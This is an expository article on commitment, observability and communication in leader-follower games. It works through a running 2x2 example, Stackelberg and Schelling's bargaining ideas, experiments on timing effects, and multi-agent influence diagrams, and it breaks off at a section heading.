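# Commitment and communication before play in games

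## Games, policies and the order of choice

Game theory is the study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. In many textbook cases everyone chooses at once. In other situations one participant decides something first. For example, a firm may build a factory before a rival decides whether to enter the market, a police force may draw up a patrol rota before a burglar picks a house, or a buyer may name a final price before the seller replies. The outcome can differ from that of simultaneous choice even when the participants, their options and the stakes are the same. The difference depends on what the first participant has decided, how much of that decision the other learns, and whether the first can still back out.

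### One small game

A *player* is any person, firm, government or machine whose choices affect the outcome of the game. An *action* is what a player does on one occasion. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. The game below has two players, a *leader* and a *follower*. The leader picks the top row (T) or the bottom row (B), and the follower picks the left column (L) or the right column (R). Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's.

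| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

This table is adapted from one in Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala's paper. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* uses the original to show the effect an early choice can have. In the original, the follower gets 1 in the bottom right cell. Here the follower gets 2, so the follower, like the leader, prefers that cell to the top left one.

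A payoff can be compared only with other payoffs of the same player. If the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1, this does not mean that the leader is happier. Adding a constant to all of one player's payoffs also makes no difference to the analysis. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses the same table as Letchford and his co-authors, except that each of the leader's payoffs is lower by 1, and all the reasoning still holds.

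Suppose that neither player sees the other's choice. If the follower plays L, the leader gets 2 from T and 1 from B. If the follower plays R, the leader gets 4 from T and 3 from B. T is better by 1 whatever the follower does, which means that T *strictly dominates* B. The follower does better with L against T (1 rather than 0) but with R against B (2 rather than 0), so it has to predict the leader's choice. If it knows the table, it can predict that the leader will play T. It therefore plays L, and the game ends at TL with payoffs of 2 and 1.

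In this argument, the leader needs to know only its own payoffs, but the follower must also know the leader's payoffs and trust the leader to act on them.

Both players end up worse off at TL than they would be at BR, where the leader would get 3 and the follower 2. The game resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects gains by betraying the other whatever the other does, but here only the leader gains by moving away from BR. Switching to T would raise its payoff from 3 to 4, and the follower, foreseeing the switch, never plays R.

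### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

Players can also randomise and react to what they have seen. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation the player might have made. Economists call a policy a strategy, which is "pure" if it involves no chance and "mixed" if it does.

When neither player observes anything, each player's policy in this game is a single number. The leader's is *p*, the probability that it plays T, and the follower's is *q*, the probability that it plays L. If the follower could see the leader's action before choosing, its policy would need two probabilities of playing L, one after T and one after B. "L after T, R after B" is then one policy, even though the follower will use only the half that matches the leader's action.

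A player can write down its whole policy before play begins, including its reactions to events that may never happen. Myerson (2009) recounts in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that John von Neumann used this in 1928 to reduce games with any number of stages to a single stage in which the players choose strategies simultaneously, and that John Nash suggested equilibrium as a general solution for games in 1951.

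A player's *expected payoff* is the average it can look forward to, given everybody's policies. Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, define it in the standard way: multiply the payoff of each possible ending by the probability of reaching it, and add up. For the leader, with unseen choices, that gives

2*pq* + 4*p*(1 − *q*) + 1(1 − *p*)*q* + 3(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 3 + *p* − 2*q*

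and for the follower

*pq* + 2(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If both toss fair coins, for instance, the leader expects 2.5 and the follower 0.75.

The leader's choice of *p* can change its payoff by at most 1, since *p* runs from 0 to 1, while the follower's choice of *q* can change the leader's payoff by 2. When choices are unseen, the leader cannot influence *q*, so it sets *p* to 1 to get the most from its own choice. If *p* had some effect on *q*, the leader might do better by giving up a little through *p* to gain more through *q*.

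A *best response* is a policy that gives a player the highest expected payoff given the other players' policies. The leader's best response to every *q* is *p* = 1. The follower's best response depends on *p*. Playing L earns it *p* and playing R earns it 2(1 − *p*), so L is better when *p* is above two thirds and R is better when *p* is below. At exactly two thirds the two actions tie, and every mixture of them is also a best response. Because of such ties, *Pure or Unstable* (2026), a recent paper on games with a leader and a follower, defines a best-response *set* for the follower and then has to specify how the follower breaks ties. When choices are unseen, the tie has little importance because the leader never plays T with probability two thirds, but it becomes important when the leader can choose *p* in anticipation of the follower's reply.

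A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, that are best responses to one another. One can look for it cell by cell:

- At TL, a leader that switched to B would drop from 2 to 1, and a follower that switched to R would drop from 1 to 0. Neither wants to move, so this is an equilibrium.
- At TR, the follower gains by switching to L.
- At BL, either player gains by switching.
- At BR, the leader gains by switching to T.

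Randomising adds no further equilibrium. The leader must play T for certain in any equilibrium, since B is always worse, and the follower must then play L for certain. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) gives the general rule, which is to remove strictly dominated strategies and repeat the process on the smaller game until no more can be removed. If one strategy is left for each player, that pair is the only Nash equilibrium. Most games cannot be reduced this far. Letchford gives an example with more than one equilibrium, including two in which neither player randomises. Each player prefers a different one of those two, and the payoffs do not determine which outcome the players will reach.

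The definition requires only that no player can gain by changing policy alone. The outcome need not be good for anyone. In this game, TL meets the definition and BR does not, even though both players prefer BR.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

The words "leader" and "follower" come from the economics of markets with few sellers. In *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (1934), the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg studied two firms that sell the same product. As Bošanský and colleagues summarise the model, the leader publicly announces how much it will sell, and the follower sets its own production after observing the announcement. The leader cannot undo what it has announced. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's older model, both firms choose at the same time. A firm that can fix its quantity first does better than it would in Cournot's model.

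The idea extends beyond firms and quantities. As Conitzer points out, one player can go first in any game with a table like the one above, provided that the leader cannot backtrack and the follower sees the leader's commitment before moving. A *commitment* is therefore an irrevocable choice of action or policy that the leader makes before the follower chooses.

"Strategic move" is a later, broader term from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who used the same tools to study wage bargaining and nuclear deterrence. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) defines it as a move that influences another person's choice in one's own favour "by affecting the other person's expectations on how one's self will behave". A player restricts their own behaviour so that the other party, choosing what is best for itself, does what the player wants.

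Schelling had in mind what he called mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. In these games a player may want the other side to learn its choice, as long as what the other side learns is true. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, a player wants to keep its choice hidden. The running game is mixed-motive because the players agree that BR beats TL but disagree about TR, which is the leader's favourite cell and gives the follower nothing.

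### What reaches the follower

If the leader chooses first, we can solve the game only after specifying what the follower sees before it chooses. The follower might see the leader's action, the leader's policy, or only a message about either.

Actions, policies and messages are easy to tell apart in airport security. Since 2007 the ARMOR program has helped Los Angeles International Airport place checkpoints at random on its approach roads and plan its dog patrols. An attacker who sees which road has a checkpoint this morning has observed an action. One who watches for months and learns how often each road has a checkpoint, but not where today's will be, has learned a policy. One who has only heard a spokesman say that every road is covered has received a message.

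In the running game, suppose that the leader tosses a fair coin to choose between T and B. If the follower sees the result before choosing, it knows which action the leader will play. If it knows only that a coin will decide, it faces *p* = ½ and must make one choice to answer both possibilities. Conitzer stresses that committing to a mixed strategy differs from randomising over which action to commit to, because in the latter case the other player sees the result of the draw.

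Policies also include rules for reacting. A leader may decide in advance how it will respond to particular actions by the follower, as it does when it makes a threat or a promise. Bošanský and colleagues note that a leader who makes a threat needs some means of enforcing it.

A message is the weakest of these. Saying "I will play B" doesn't change the leader's payoffs, and the leader remains free to play T, which still gives it a payoff 1 higher. Economists call such statements *cheap talk*, and whether a follower has any reason to listen to them depends on the game.

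### What to ask of a first choice

Schelling's best-known illustration, from *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956), is the sale of a house. A buyer values the house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. Saying so would not persuade the seller, who knows what the house is worth to the buyer. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He would therefore truly refuse to pay more than $16,000, and the seller can only accept or reject that offer.

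The bet works only if the seller knows about it. A buyer who bets in secret gives up options and gains nothing. One should therefore check whether the other player sees any supposed first choice. As Schelling says, his examples all depend on communicating the commitment persuasively as well as making it.

The bet also has to hold, and Schelling points out that it might not. The seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum for releasing the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. Contracts of this sort often just shift the negotiation to the third party. So it also matters whether the choice binds the player who made it, and who could release that player.

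An analysis that takes the order of play as given may miss the part of the contest that decides the outcome. Schelling imagines a country in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final. There the buyer wins by saying "$16,000, cross my heart", unless the seller has already shouted "$19,000, cross my heart". Each wants to speak first, so they compete over the order itself. If they bargain by letter, each may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. Stackelberg's market model, by contrast, assumes that one firm is the leader.

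The following sections first cover ways to write down and draw what each player knows, then the best action or policy for a leader to commit to. Later sections examine who picks the order, whether the follower sees the first choice, whether the leader can undo it, and what an announcement alone can achieve. The *value of commitment* is the leader's payoff with a visible commitment minus its payoff in the baseline, where both players choose unseen. In this game it is 2.

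## Writing down what each player knows when it chooses

A payoff table lists the players' actions and payoffs, but it has no place for what the follower sees before it chooses. A *game tree* does. The tree starts at a single point, or *node*, where one player makes the first choice. A branch leaves the node for each available action and leads either to another node, where a player chooses next, or to an ending with its payoffs. If the leader in the running game acts first and the follower sees the action, the tree looks like this:

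```
                     leader
                  T /      \ B
            follower        follower
           L /    \ R      L /    \ R
          2, 1    4, 0    1, 0    3, 2
```

The follower chooses at the left-hand node after T and at the right-hand node after B. If it cannot see the leader's action, it does not know which node it has reached. The two nodes then form one *information set*, which *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines as a set of decision nodes that a player cannot tell apart when it has to choose at any one of them. The follower therefore has to behave the same way at both nodes. Diagrams usually join the nodes with a dashed line.

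A policy needs one set of probabilities for each information set, so the follower's policy is one number with the dashed line and two without it.

Information sets can also express partial knowledge. Suppose an airport has three approach roads and an attacker can watch only the first. If the checkpoint is on that road, the attacker knows where it is. If not, the attacker knows only that it is on one of the other two, so the nodes for those two roads form one information set. A signal that is sometimes wrong also requires chance moves in the tree, which a later section covers. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) compares trees with a graph, described in the next section, that shows more directly who observes what.

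### Order in time and order of information

With the dashed line in place, the leader still moves first but gains nothing from it. We can redraw the tree with the follower at the top and the leader below it, unable to see what the follower did. Each player has the same policies in both trees, and each pair of policies gives the same payoffs. Both trees therefore reduce to the table in the previous section, with TL as the only equilibrium. If one firm posts a sealed bid on Monday and another posts one on Friday, they are playing the same game as two firms that post their bids in the same minute, as long as nobody opens the first bid before the second is posted.

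In standard theory, the order of play matters only through what it allows players to know. An earlier move that nobody sees is equivalent to a simultaneous one. This rule goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which calls order in time "anteriority" and order of information "preliminarity". *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form* (Rapoport, 1997) quotes the book's summary of how the two are related: "Preliminarity implies anteriority, but need not be implied by it". A player can know about a choice only after somebody has made it, but may still not know about it long afterwards.

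The order of information also differs from the order of time in that it need not be transitive. If Ann acts before Bob and Bob before Carol, then Ann acts before Carol. But Bob may know what Ann did, and Carol may know what Bob did, while Carol does not know what Ann did. Von Neumann and Morgenstern built the game tree on the order of information and defined a strategy without reference to time.

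### Matching pennies

They also studied zero-sum games in which each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. They compared each such game with two easier versions that differ in what the players know. In the minorant game, the second player knows the first player's choice before choosing, and in the majorant game, the first player knows the second player's. Knowing the opponent's choice cannot hurt a player in a zero-sum game, since the player is free to ignore it. The first player's prospects in the original game must therefore lie between its results in the two versions.

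In matching pennies, that range is as wide as it can be. Each player shows heads or tails. The leader wins 1 from the follower if the coins match and pays 1 if they do not. A follower who sees the leader's coin shows the opposite side, and the leader loses 1. If the leader sees the follower's coin, the leader matches it and wins 1. When neither sees the other's coin, the only equilibrium is for each to choose heads with probability one half, which gives both an expected payoff of 0.

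Now suppose the follower knows the leader's policy but does not see the coin. If the leader shows heads with probability *p*, its expected payoff is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 when the follower shows heads and 1 − 2*p* when the follower shows tails. The follower picks whichever gives the leader less. At *p* = 0.6, the follower shows tails and the leader expects to lose 0.2. At *p* = ½, both payoffs are 0, so knowing the policy doesn't help the follower. The leader can therefore still expect 0 when the follower knows its policy, the same as when the follower sees nothing, but it loses 1 when the follower sees its action.

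Von Neumann had proved in 1928 that this holds in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. As Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, put the theorem, there is an amount that one player can guarantee as its expected gain, and the other as its maximum expected loss, even if each knows the other's strategy. Written as an equation, with *u*(*p*, *q*) for the leader's expected payoff, it is

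max over *p* of min over *q* of *u*(*p*, *q*) = min over *q* of max over *p* of *u*(*p*, *q*).

On the left, the leader fixes its policy and the follower replies, and on the right, the follower goes first. Conitzer points out that the best policy to commit to in a zero-sum game is also an equilibrium policy when neither player sees the other's choice. The leader can therefore randomise to protect itself in case its policy is discovered, but it can never profit from being seen, as it can in the running game, where the players' interests partly coincide.

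### Two equilibria when the follower sees the action

If the follower sees the leader's action in the running game, it has four policies that involve no chance. It can always play L, always play R, match the leader's choice with its own preferred reply (L after T, R after B), or do the reverse. The leader still has only T and B, because it sees nothing before it chooses. This gives a larger table:

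| | Always L | L after T, R after B | R after T, L after B | Always R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays T | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T no longer dominates B, because against "L after T, R after B" the leader gets 3 from B and only 2 from T. When the leader plays B, the follower gets 2, its highest payoff in the table, so neither player wants to change. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium and lead to BR, which both players preferred to TL but could not reach when the follower chose without seeing the leader's choice.

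In a second equilibrium without randomisation, the leader plays T and the follower's policy is "always L". If the leader switched to B, the follower would still play L and the leader would get 1 instead of 2. The follower has no reason to switch either. It gets 1, and changing its reply to B would not affect its payoff because the leader plays T. The outcome is TL, the same as if the follower had not seen the leader's choice.

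The leader stays at T because the follower plans to play L after B, which works as a threat. But if the leader did play B, the follower would get 0 from L and 2 from R, so it would choose R. Nash equilibrium allows the threat because a policy only has to be optimal against what the other player actually does. When the leader plays T, the follower never has to carry out the threat, so the threat doesn't lower its payoff.

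A *subgame* is a part of the tree that starts at a single node, contains everything that follows from it, and does not split any information set. A set of policies is a *subgame perfect equilibrium* if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The follower's node after B starts a subgame with one player and two actions. L is not a best response there, so the second equilibrium is not subgame perfect.

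*Backward induction* finds what survives by solving the last choices first. After T the follower plays L, and after B it plays R. The leader therefore gets 2 from T and 3 from B, so it plays B. Conitzer solves his version of the game the same way.

The argument also rules out less extreme threats. If the follower plays L after T and plays R after B with probability *r*, the leader expects 1 + 2*r* from B, so T is a best response whenever *r* is one half or less. Each such policy gives another Nash equilibrium with outcome TL, but once the leader has played B, the follower's only best response is *r* = 1.

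This threat is odd because it hurts the follower, who gets 1 when the threat works and 2 when the leader ignores it. By contrast, a shop that threatens a price war to keep a competitor out wants the competitor to believe it. Both players would prefer to leave the second equilibrium, and the follower has no wish to carry out its threat. But it gains nothing by dropping the threat unless the leader learns of the change and responds.

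When the follower cannot see the leader's action, subgame perfection rules out no Nash equilibria. The follower's two nodes lie in one information set, so neither can start a subgame, and the only subgame is the whole game.

### Experiments on earlier but unseen moves

If the rule about unseen moves describes how people play, telling them who chooses first should not change their behaviour unless they also learn what that person chose. Researchers have tested this mostly with the *battle of the sexes*, a game in which two players want to coordinate but disagree about how. In Rapoport's version, TL gives the leader 5 and the follower 1, BR gives them 1 and 5, and the other two cells give both players nothing. TL and BR are both equilibria when the follower cannot see the leader's choice. If the follower could see it, the leader would play T and the follower's best reply would be L.

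The economist David Kreps wrote in 1990 that when he had students at Stanford play this kind of game, the player who moved first got their preferred equilibrium over 70 percent of the time, although the other player did not see the move. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993) observed the effect in a controlled experiment, reported in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*. They mainly studied what happens when one player can take a guaranteed payoff instead of playing, but they also compared simultaneous play with play in a known order. When both players chose at once, 62 percent of row players and 65 percent of column players chose the action from their own preferred equilibrium. When the row player chose first, still unseen, 88 percent of row players and 30 percent of column players did so.

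So row players became bolder and column players gave way. If these choices are paired at random, the row player's favourite outcome rises from 22 to 62 percent of pairs, and the share of pairs that coordinate at all rises from 46 to 65 percent. Column players as a group lose influence over the outcome, but fewer pairs end up with nothing.

Rapoport found a similar effect with three players. He had 36 students at Baylor University play in groups of three, with each player choosing one of three options. If all three chose the same option, one player got $10, another $6 and the third $2, and the option determined who got which amount. Otherwise, they got nothing. The groups and roles changed on every trial, so nobody could build a reputation. On 20 of the 60 trials, the players knew the order of moves but not the earlier choices. Anyone who ignored the order would pick the first mover's favourite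 about a third of the time. The students picked it 61 percent of the time in the first ten of these trials and 64 percent in the second ten. Fourteen of the 36 followed the order on at least 17 of their 20 trials, while others hardly ever did.

Such results have two explanations. Players who face several equilibria need a way to choose the same one, and "the first mover gets their favourite" may just be a convention for doing so, like driving on the left. Or players may reason as if the later mover could see the earlier move, which researchers call *virtual observability*. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in the battle of the sexes.

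Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004), in *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games*, looked for games that would separate them. One was ultimatum bargaining, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. The other was the weak-link game, where three players each choose an effort level from 1 to 7. A player who chooses *e* in a group whose lowest choice is *m* receives 0.6 + 0.2*m* − 0.1*e*. The game has an equilibrium at each level, with all three players choosing that level, and they all prefer the one at 7 (1.3 each, against 0.7 at level 1). None of these equilibria favours the first mover over the others, so a convention that favours the first mover doesn't help players choose among them. But if later players could see a first choice of 7, they could safely choose 7 too.

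Weber and colleagues found that the order of unseen moves changed behaviour in both games, "but not substantially". In the weak-link game, the average choice was about one level higher when players moved in a known order.

Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, argued that even this small effect came from the design. The groups stayed together for several rounds, the same person always moved first, and everyone learned the results after each round. A first mover could therefore choose a high level in round one, accept a loss, and show the others what to expect in round two. Li repeated the experiment in Shanghai with fixed groups and again found a difference of about one level. The difference was the same size when all three players chose simultaneously and were only labelled "first", "second" and "last". But when he reshuffled the groups every round,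 the average choice began at 3.3 and fell to about 1.2.

That last test had only nine participants, and Li reported no simultaneous game with reshuffled groups to compare it with, so the decline could have hidden a small effect of timing. In his more informative second experiment, 42 students played a two-player *stag hunt*, in which a cooperative action pays 0.9 if both choose it and nothing to someone who chooses it alone, while a safe action pays 0.6 or 0.3. Partners changed every round. The students chose the cooperative action 21 percent of the time when one player moved first without the other seeing the choice, and 23 percent when they moved together. These rates show no sign of a timing effect, but individual sessions ranged from 8 to 41 percent, so a modest effect in either direction is possible.

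Li's objection does not apply to Rapoport's coordination game, where the groups changed on every trial. Nor does it apply to another of Rapoport's experiments, in which 45 students at the University of Haifa got no feedback at all. In groups of five, they asked for units from a common pool of unknown size. If the requests added up to more than the pool held, everyone got nothing. Each student knew their place in the order of requests but not what earlier players had asked for.

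In one condition, the pool was equally likely to hold any amount from 0 to 1,000. A player who asks for *r* when the others ask for *R* in total then expects *r*(1 − (*r* + *R*)/1,000), which is highest at *r* = (1,000 − *R*)/2. If all five do this, each asks for 1,000/6, or about 167. Apart from hopeless cases in which the others already ask for at least 1,000, this is the only equilibrium without randomisation, so there is little for a convention to choose between. The students nevertheless asked for 182 on average when they were first and 121 when they were last. In an earlier study where players could see the previous requests, the averages were 205 and 125. (Had those players used backward induction, the first would have asked for 500 and the last for about 31.)

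This is the best evidence that people sometimes treat an earlier move as if they could see it, although the effect was weaker when the possible pool sizes covered a narrower range, and not statistically significant when the students knew the exact size. In a third experiment, Rapoport had 70 students decide whether to contribute to a shared prize that required four contributors out of seven. If choices had been visible, the first three students could have held back and left the last four to contribute. The students knew only their position, and they contributed 15 percent of the time in first place and 40 percent in last place. But many people do not react to the order at all. When Rapoport moved the students from an early position to a late one or the reverse, 50 of the 70 made the same choice in the first pair of games and 42 in the second.

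### Doubt about whether the follower can see

Penta and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Rationalizability, Observability and Common Knowledge*, offer an explanation that does not require anybody to be irrational. The standard rule assumes it is *common knowledge* that the first move is hidden, meaning that both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The paper keeps the payoffs and the order of moves as common knowledge, but allows doubt about whether the follower can see the first move.

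The leader can benefit even from a small chance that the follower will see its action. In Rapoport's battle of the sexes, suppose the leader thinks this will happen with probability *s*. Playing T gives the leader an expected payoff of at least 5*s*, because a follower who sees T will play L. Playing B gives it at most 1. If *s* is above one fifth, the leader should therefore play T, whatever it expects from a follower who cannot see its action.

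More surprisingly, the doubt can be far removed from the facts. Suppose that both players know the action is hidden.

1. If the follower thinks the leader takes it for granted that the action is visible, the follower expects T and plays L.
2. If the leader thinks the follower reasons in this way, it expects L and plays T.
3. If the follower thinks the leader reasons as in step 2, it again expects T and plays L.

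Each further step gives the same two actions. Even if the players agree through any finite number of layers of belief that the move is hidden, a mistaken belief one layer further up still leads to the leader's favourite equilibrium. Penta and Zuazo-Garin prove that in a large class of games this happens for almost all patterns of belief, meaning an open and dense set of them. They present it as a model of how people behave "as if" they reasoned this way, and do not claim that anyone goes through the steps.

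The theory fits the battle of the sexes better than it fits Li's stag hunt. The stag hunt also belongs to the class, and under the theory both players should choose the cooperative action, but Li's students mostly avoided it.

The running game is outside the class because the theorem requires the outcome that a visible leader would choose to also be an equilibrium of the game with unseen choices, and BR is not. T dominates B for a leader that knows its action is hidden, so no belief about what the follower believes can make it play B. The leader will play B only if it thinks the follower has at least a 50% chance of seeing its action.

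## Drawing who observes what

A game tree shows what each player knows, but it grows quickly, and a reader must compare payoffs across its branches to see which choices affect whom. In *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, Koller and Milch (2001) proposed a more compact drawing, the *multi-agent influence diagram*, or MAID. It has one node for each decision, even if that decision would appear at many points in the tree.

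### Nodes and edges

A MAID has three kinds of node. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, stand for the players' choices. Chance nodes, drawn as circles, stand for events that no player controls, such as the weather or an error in a signal. Payoff nodes, drawn as diamonds, stand for what a player receives, and a player's total payoff is the sum of their payoff nodes. In the drawings below, square brackets mark decisions, round brackets mark chance events and angle brackets mark payoffs.

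This diagram shows the game from the running example when neither player sees the other's choice. Both players' payoffs depend on the same two decisions, so a single node can represent both payoffs.

```
   [leader]        [follower]
          \        /
           v      v
      <payoffs of both players>
```

The meaning of an edge depends on where it ends. An edge into a payoff or chance node means that the node depends on the one at the other end. An edge into a decision node means that the player observes the node at the other end before choosing. Neither decision above has an incoming edge, so each player chooses without observing anything. The missing edge between the decisions means the same thing as the dashed line in the tree.

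The diagram also leaves out the order in time. The previous section showed this game as two trees, one with the leader at the top and one with the follower at the top. Both trees have this same diagram.

If the follower sees the leader's action, the diagram gains an edge:

```
   [leader] -----> [follower]
          \        /
           v      v
      <payoffs of both players>
```

Edges may not form a loop, since the leader can't observe a choice that the follower makes only after observing the leader's.

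In a third version, the follower sees a signal that is sometimes wrong:

```
   [leader] ---> (signal) ---> [follower]
          \                    /
           v                  v
          <payoffs of both players>
```

Here the follower observes the signal but not the action, because no edge runs directly from one decision to the other.

### From a diagram to probabilities

Calculating with the drawing requires numbers. Each chance node has a table that gives the probability of each outcome for every combination of values of the nodes that point into it. Each payoff node has a table of payoffs. Decision nodes have no table at first, because the players supply it. A *decision rule* is the part of a player's policy that governs a single decision, and it has the same form as a chance node's table.

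Once every decision has a rule, the diagram becomes an ordinary probability model of a kind known as a Bayesian network. The probability of any complete course of play is the product of one entry from each table. In the version with a signal, that is

P(leader's action) × P(signal, given the leader's action) × P(follower's action, given the signal).

For example, suppose the leader tosses a fair coin to choose between T and B, the signal is right nine times in ten, and the follower plays L when the signal indicates T and R when it indicates B. The probability that the leader plays T, the signal is wrong and the follower plays R is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05. Weighting the payoffs from the four possible courses of play by their probabilities gives an expected payoff of 2.5 for the leader and 1.35 for the follower. The follower's expected payoff was only 0.75 when both players tossed coins and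 saw nothing.

### What a tree hides, and what a diagram hides

A diagram shows at a glance what each payoff depends on. Hammond and colleagues use the example of a worker, either hard-working or lazy, who decides whether to get a degree. A firm sees the degree but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to make an offer. The firm wants to hire hard workers and doesn't care about the degree itself, so the diagram has no edge from the worker's decision to the firm's payoff. To learn this from the tree, a reader has to check that the firm's payoffs match in every pair of endings that differ only in the degree.

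Diagrams can also be much smaller than game trees. Koller and Milch describe a road being built from north to south, with plots of land along both sides. When the road reaches a plot, the plot's owner decides what to build, knowing how suitable the land is and what stands on the two plots immediately to the north. Apart from the payoffs, the diagram has one chance node and one decision node for each plot, and at most three edges lead into any decision. With four plots and three possible values for each chance event and decision, the tree has 6,561 endings, and adding two more plots multiplies that number by 81.

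Trees are better than diagrams for games whose sequence of decisions depends on what happens along the way. If one of the leader's actions ends the game at once, the tree has a short branch. A diagram still contains the follower's decision and needs a dummy value for when the follower never gets to choose. Koller and Milch warn that a diagram with plain tables can become exponentially larger than the tree in such games. Hammond and colleagues avoid this by storing the probabilities in small trees, but the drawing still doesn't show that the game may stop early. Diagrams are also awkward for games in which either player might go first, as in Schelling's example of two people who both hurry to make a final offer, because the edges have to point one way.

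### Paths that carry information

To find out whether one player needs to know another's decision rule, we have to know when learning about one node can change the probabilities at another. *D-separation* is a way to read this off the graph. It considers every path between the two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether something blocks it. There are three cases for a node B in the middle of a path:

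- In a chain, A → B → C, information passes unless we have observed B.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, information also passes unless we have observed B.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, information passes only if we have observed B or something downstream of it.

A path is blocked if at least one node on it is blocked. If every path between two nodes is blocked, the nodes are d-separated, and they are independent whatever numbers the tables contain. If any path between them is open, they depend on each other for at least some numbers in the tables.

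The collider is the surprising case, and an example from Koller and Milch helps to explain it. Alice wants to build a patio with an ocean view, but her neighbour Bob's tree is in the way, and she considers poisoning it. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it looks sick, and he may pay for a tree doctor, who improves its chances. Alice later decides whether to build, knowing whether a doctor came but not how the tree is doing.

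Poison, sickness and the death of the tree form a chain. Once Bob has seen that the tree is sick, learning about the poison would not help him predict whether it will die. The doctor's visit is a collider, because it depends on both the tree's health and Bob's habits. Alice can't learn anything about the tree from Bob's habits alone, but once she has seen the doctor, they affect what she can infer about its health. She can conclude that the tree is sick if Bob calls a doctor only for sick trees, but the visit is no evidence of sickness if he calls one every year.

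### The test for strategic relevance

One decision rule is *strategically relevant* to another if changing the first can change which version of the second is optimal. Koller and Milch turned this into a test on the graph. To check whether the rule at decision D′ is relevant to the rule at decision D:

1. Add a new node that stands for the rule at D′, with a single edge into D′.
2. Treat D, and everything the player observes before choosing at D, as observed.
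3. Look for an open path from the new node to any of that player's payoffs downstream of D.

The player at D compares the payoffs it can expect from each action, given what it has seen. Another rule can affect this comparison only by changing the probabilities of those payoffs, which requires an open path.

If there is no open path, the rule at D′ is irrelevant whatever the numbers are. An open path means that the rule is relevant for at least some numbers that fit the diagram, though perhaps not for those in the game being studied. No test that uses only the graph can do better. A computer can run this test on all pairs of decisions in time that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

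In the story of the tree, Bob doesn't need to know how likely Alice is to use poison, because his view of the tree blocks the path. But Alice needs to know Bob's rule when she decides about the patio, because the doctor's visit opens a path through the collider. Someone who observes an action still needs the rule behind it to interpret the action if it depends on something they can't see.

### The running game under the test

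When neither player sees the other's choice, each player's rule is relevant to the other's, as far as the graph can show. To test whether the follower's rule is relevant to the leader's, we add a node that points into the follower's decision. The path from this node through the follower's decision to the leader's payoff is open, because it is a chain and the leader hasn't observed the node in the middle. The same is true with the players swapped.

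In the running game, only one of these dependences holds. The follower's best response changes when the leader's probability of playing T passes two thirds, but the leader's best response is always T. If the leader's payoff at BR were 5 instead of 3, the leader would prefer B against R and T against L, and both dependences would hold. The diagram would look the same, because it shows that the leader's payoff depends on both players' actions but not whether one of the leader's actions dominates the other.

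When the follower sees the leader's action, every path from the leader's rule to the follower's payoff runs through the leader's decision. Observing that decision blocks these paths, so the follower can choose its reply to each action without knowing how likely that action was. The follower's rule remains relevant to the leader's, because the leader doesn't see what the follower will do. We can therefore use backward induction again, finding the follower's rule first (L after T, R after B) and then the leader's, which is to play B.

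Later versions of the definition of relevance, including the one Hammond and colleagues use, have an extra condition for observations with probability zero, so that a bad reply to an action that never happens doesn't count as relevance. Without this condition, the leader's rule would seem to matter here because, as in the tree, "always L" is a best response only to a leader who is certain to play T.

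The extra edge can also determine which of several equilibria the players reach. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) describes a defender who either prepares to retaliate or bluffs, and an adversary who either attacks or holds back. If the adversary attacks and the defender retaliates, each side's payoff is −1,000, while all other payoffs lie between −1 and 1. If the adversary can't see whether the defender is bluffing, there are two equilibria without randomisation: the defender prepares to retaliate and the adversary holds back, or the defender bluffs and the adversary attacks. If the adversary can see whether the defender is bluffing, only the first outcome is subgame perfect.

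With a noisy signal, the follower observes the signal but not the action. The path from the leader's rule through the leader's decision to the follower's payoff is open again, and each rule is relevant to the other. This is true however small the noise is. Even if the signal is wrong only once in a million times, a follower who knows that the leader always plays T should treat a signal of B as an error.

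The test gives only a yes or a no, not a measure of how much the noise matters. The diagram is the same whether the signal is wrong 1 percent of the time or 40 percent. At 1 percent, the follower should obey the signal whenever the leader's probability of playing T is between about 0.02 and 0.995, and can ignore the leader's exact rule within that range. Outside it, whether the signal is worth following depends on the rule. A later section covers how noise affects the equilibria.

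Noise doesn't always restore mutual relevance. Koller and Milch give a case in which the follower's information is imperfect but "perfect enough". If the follower's payoff depended on the signal instead of the leader's action, as it might for a clerk whose job is to record a meter reading correctly, the observed signal would block the path, and the follower would not need to know the leader's rule.

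### Solving a game in parts

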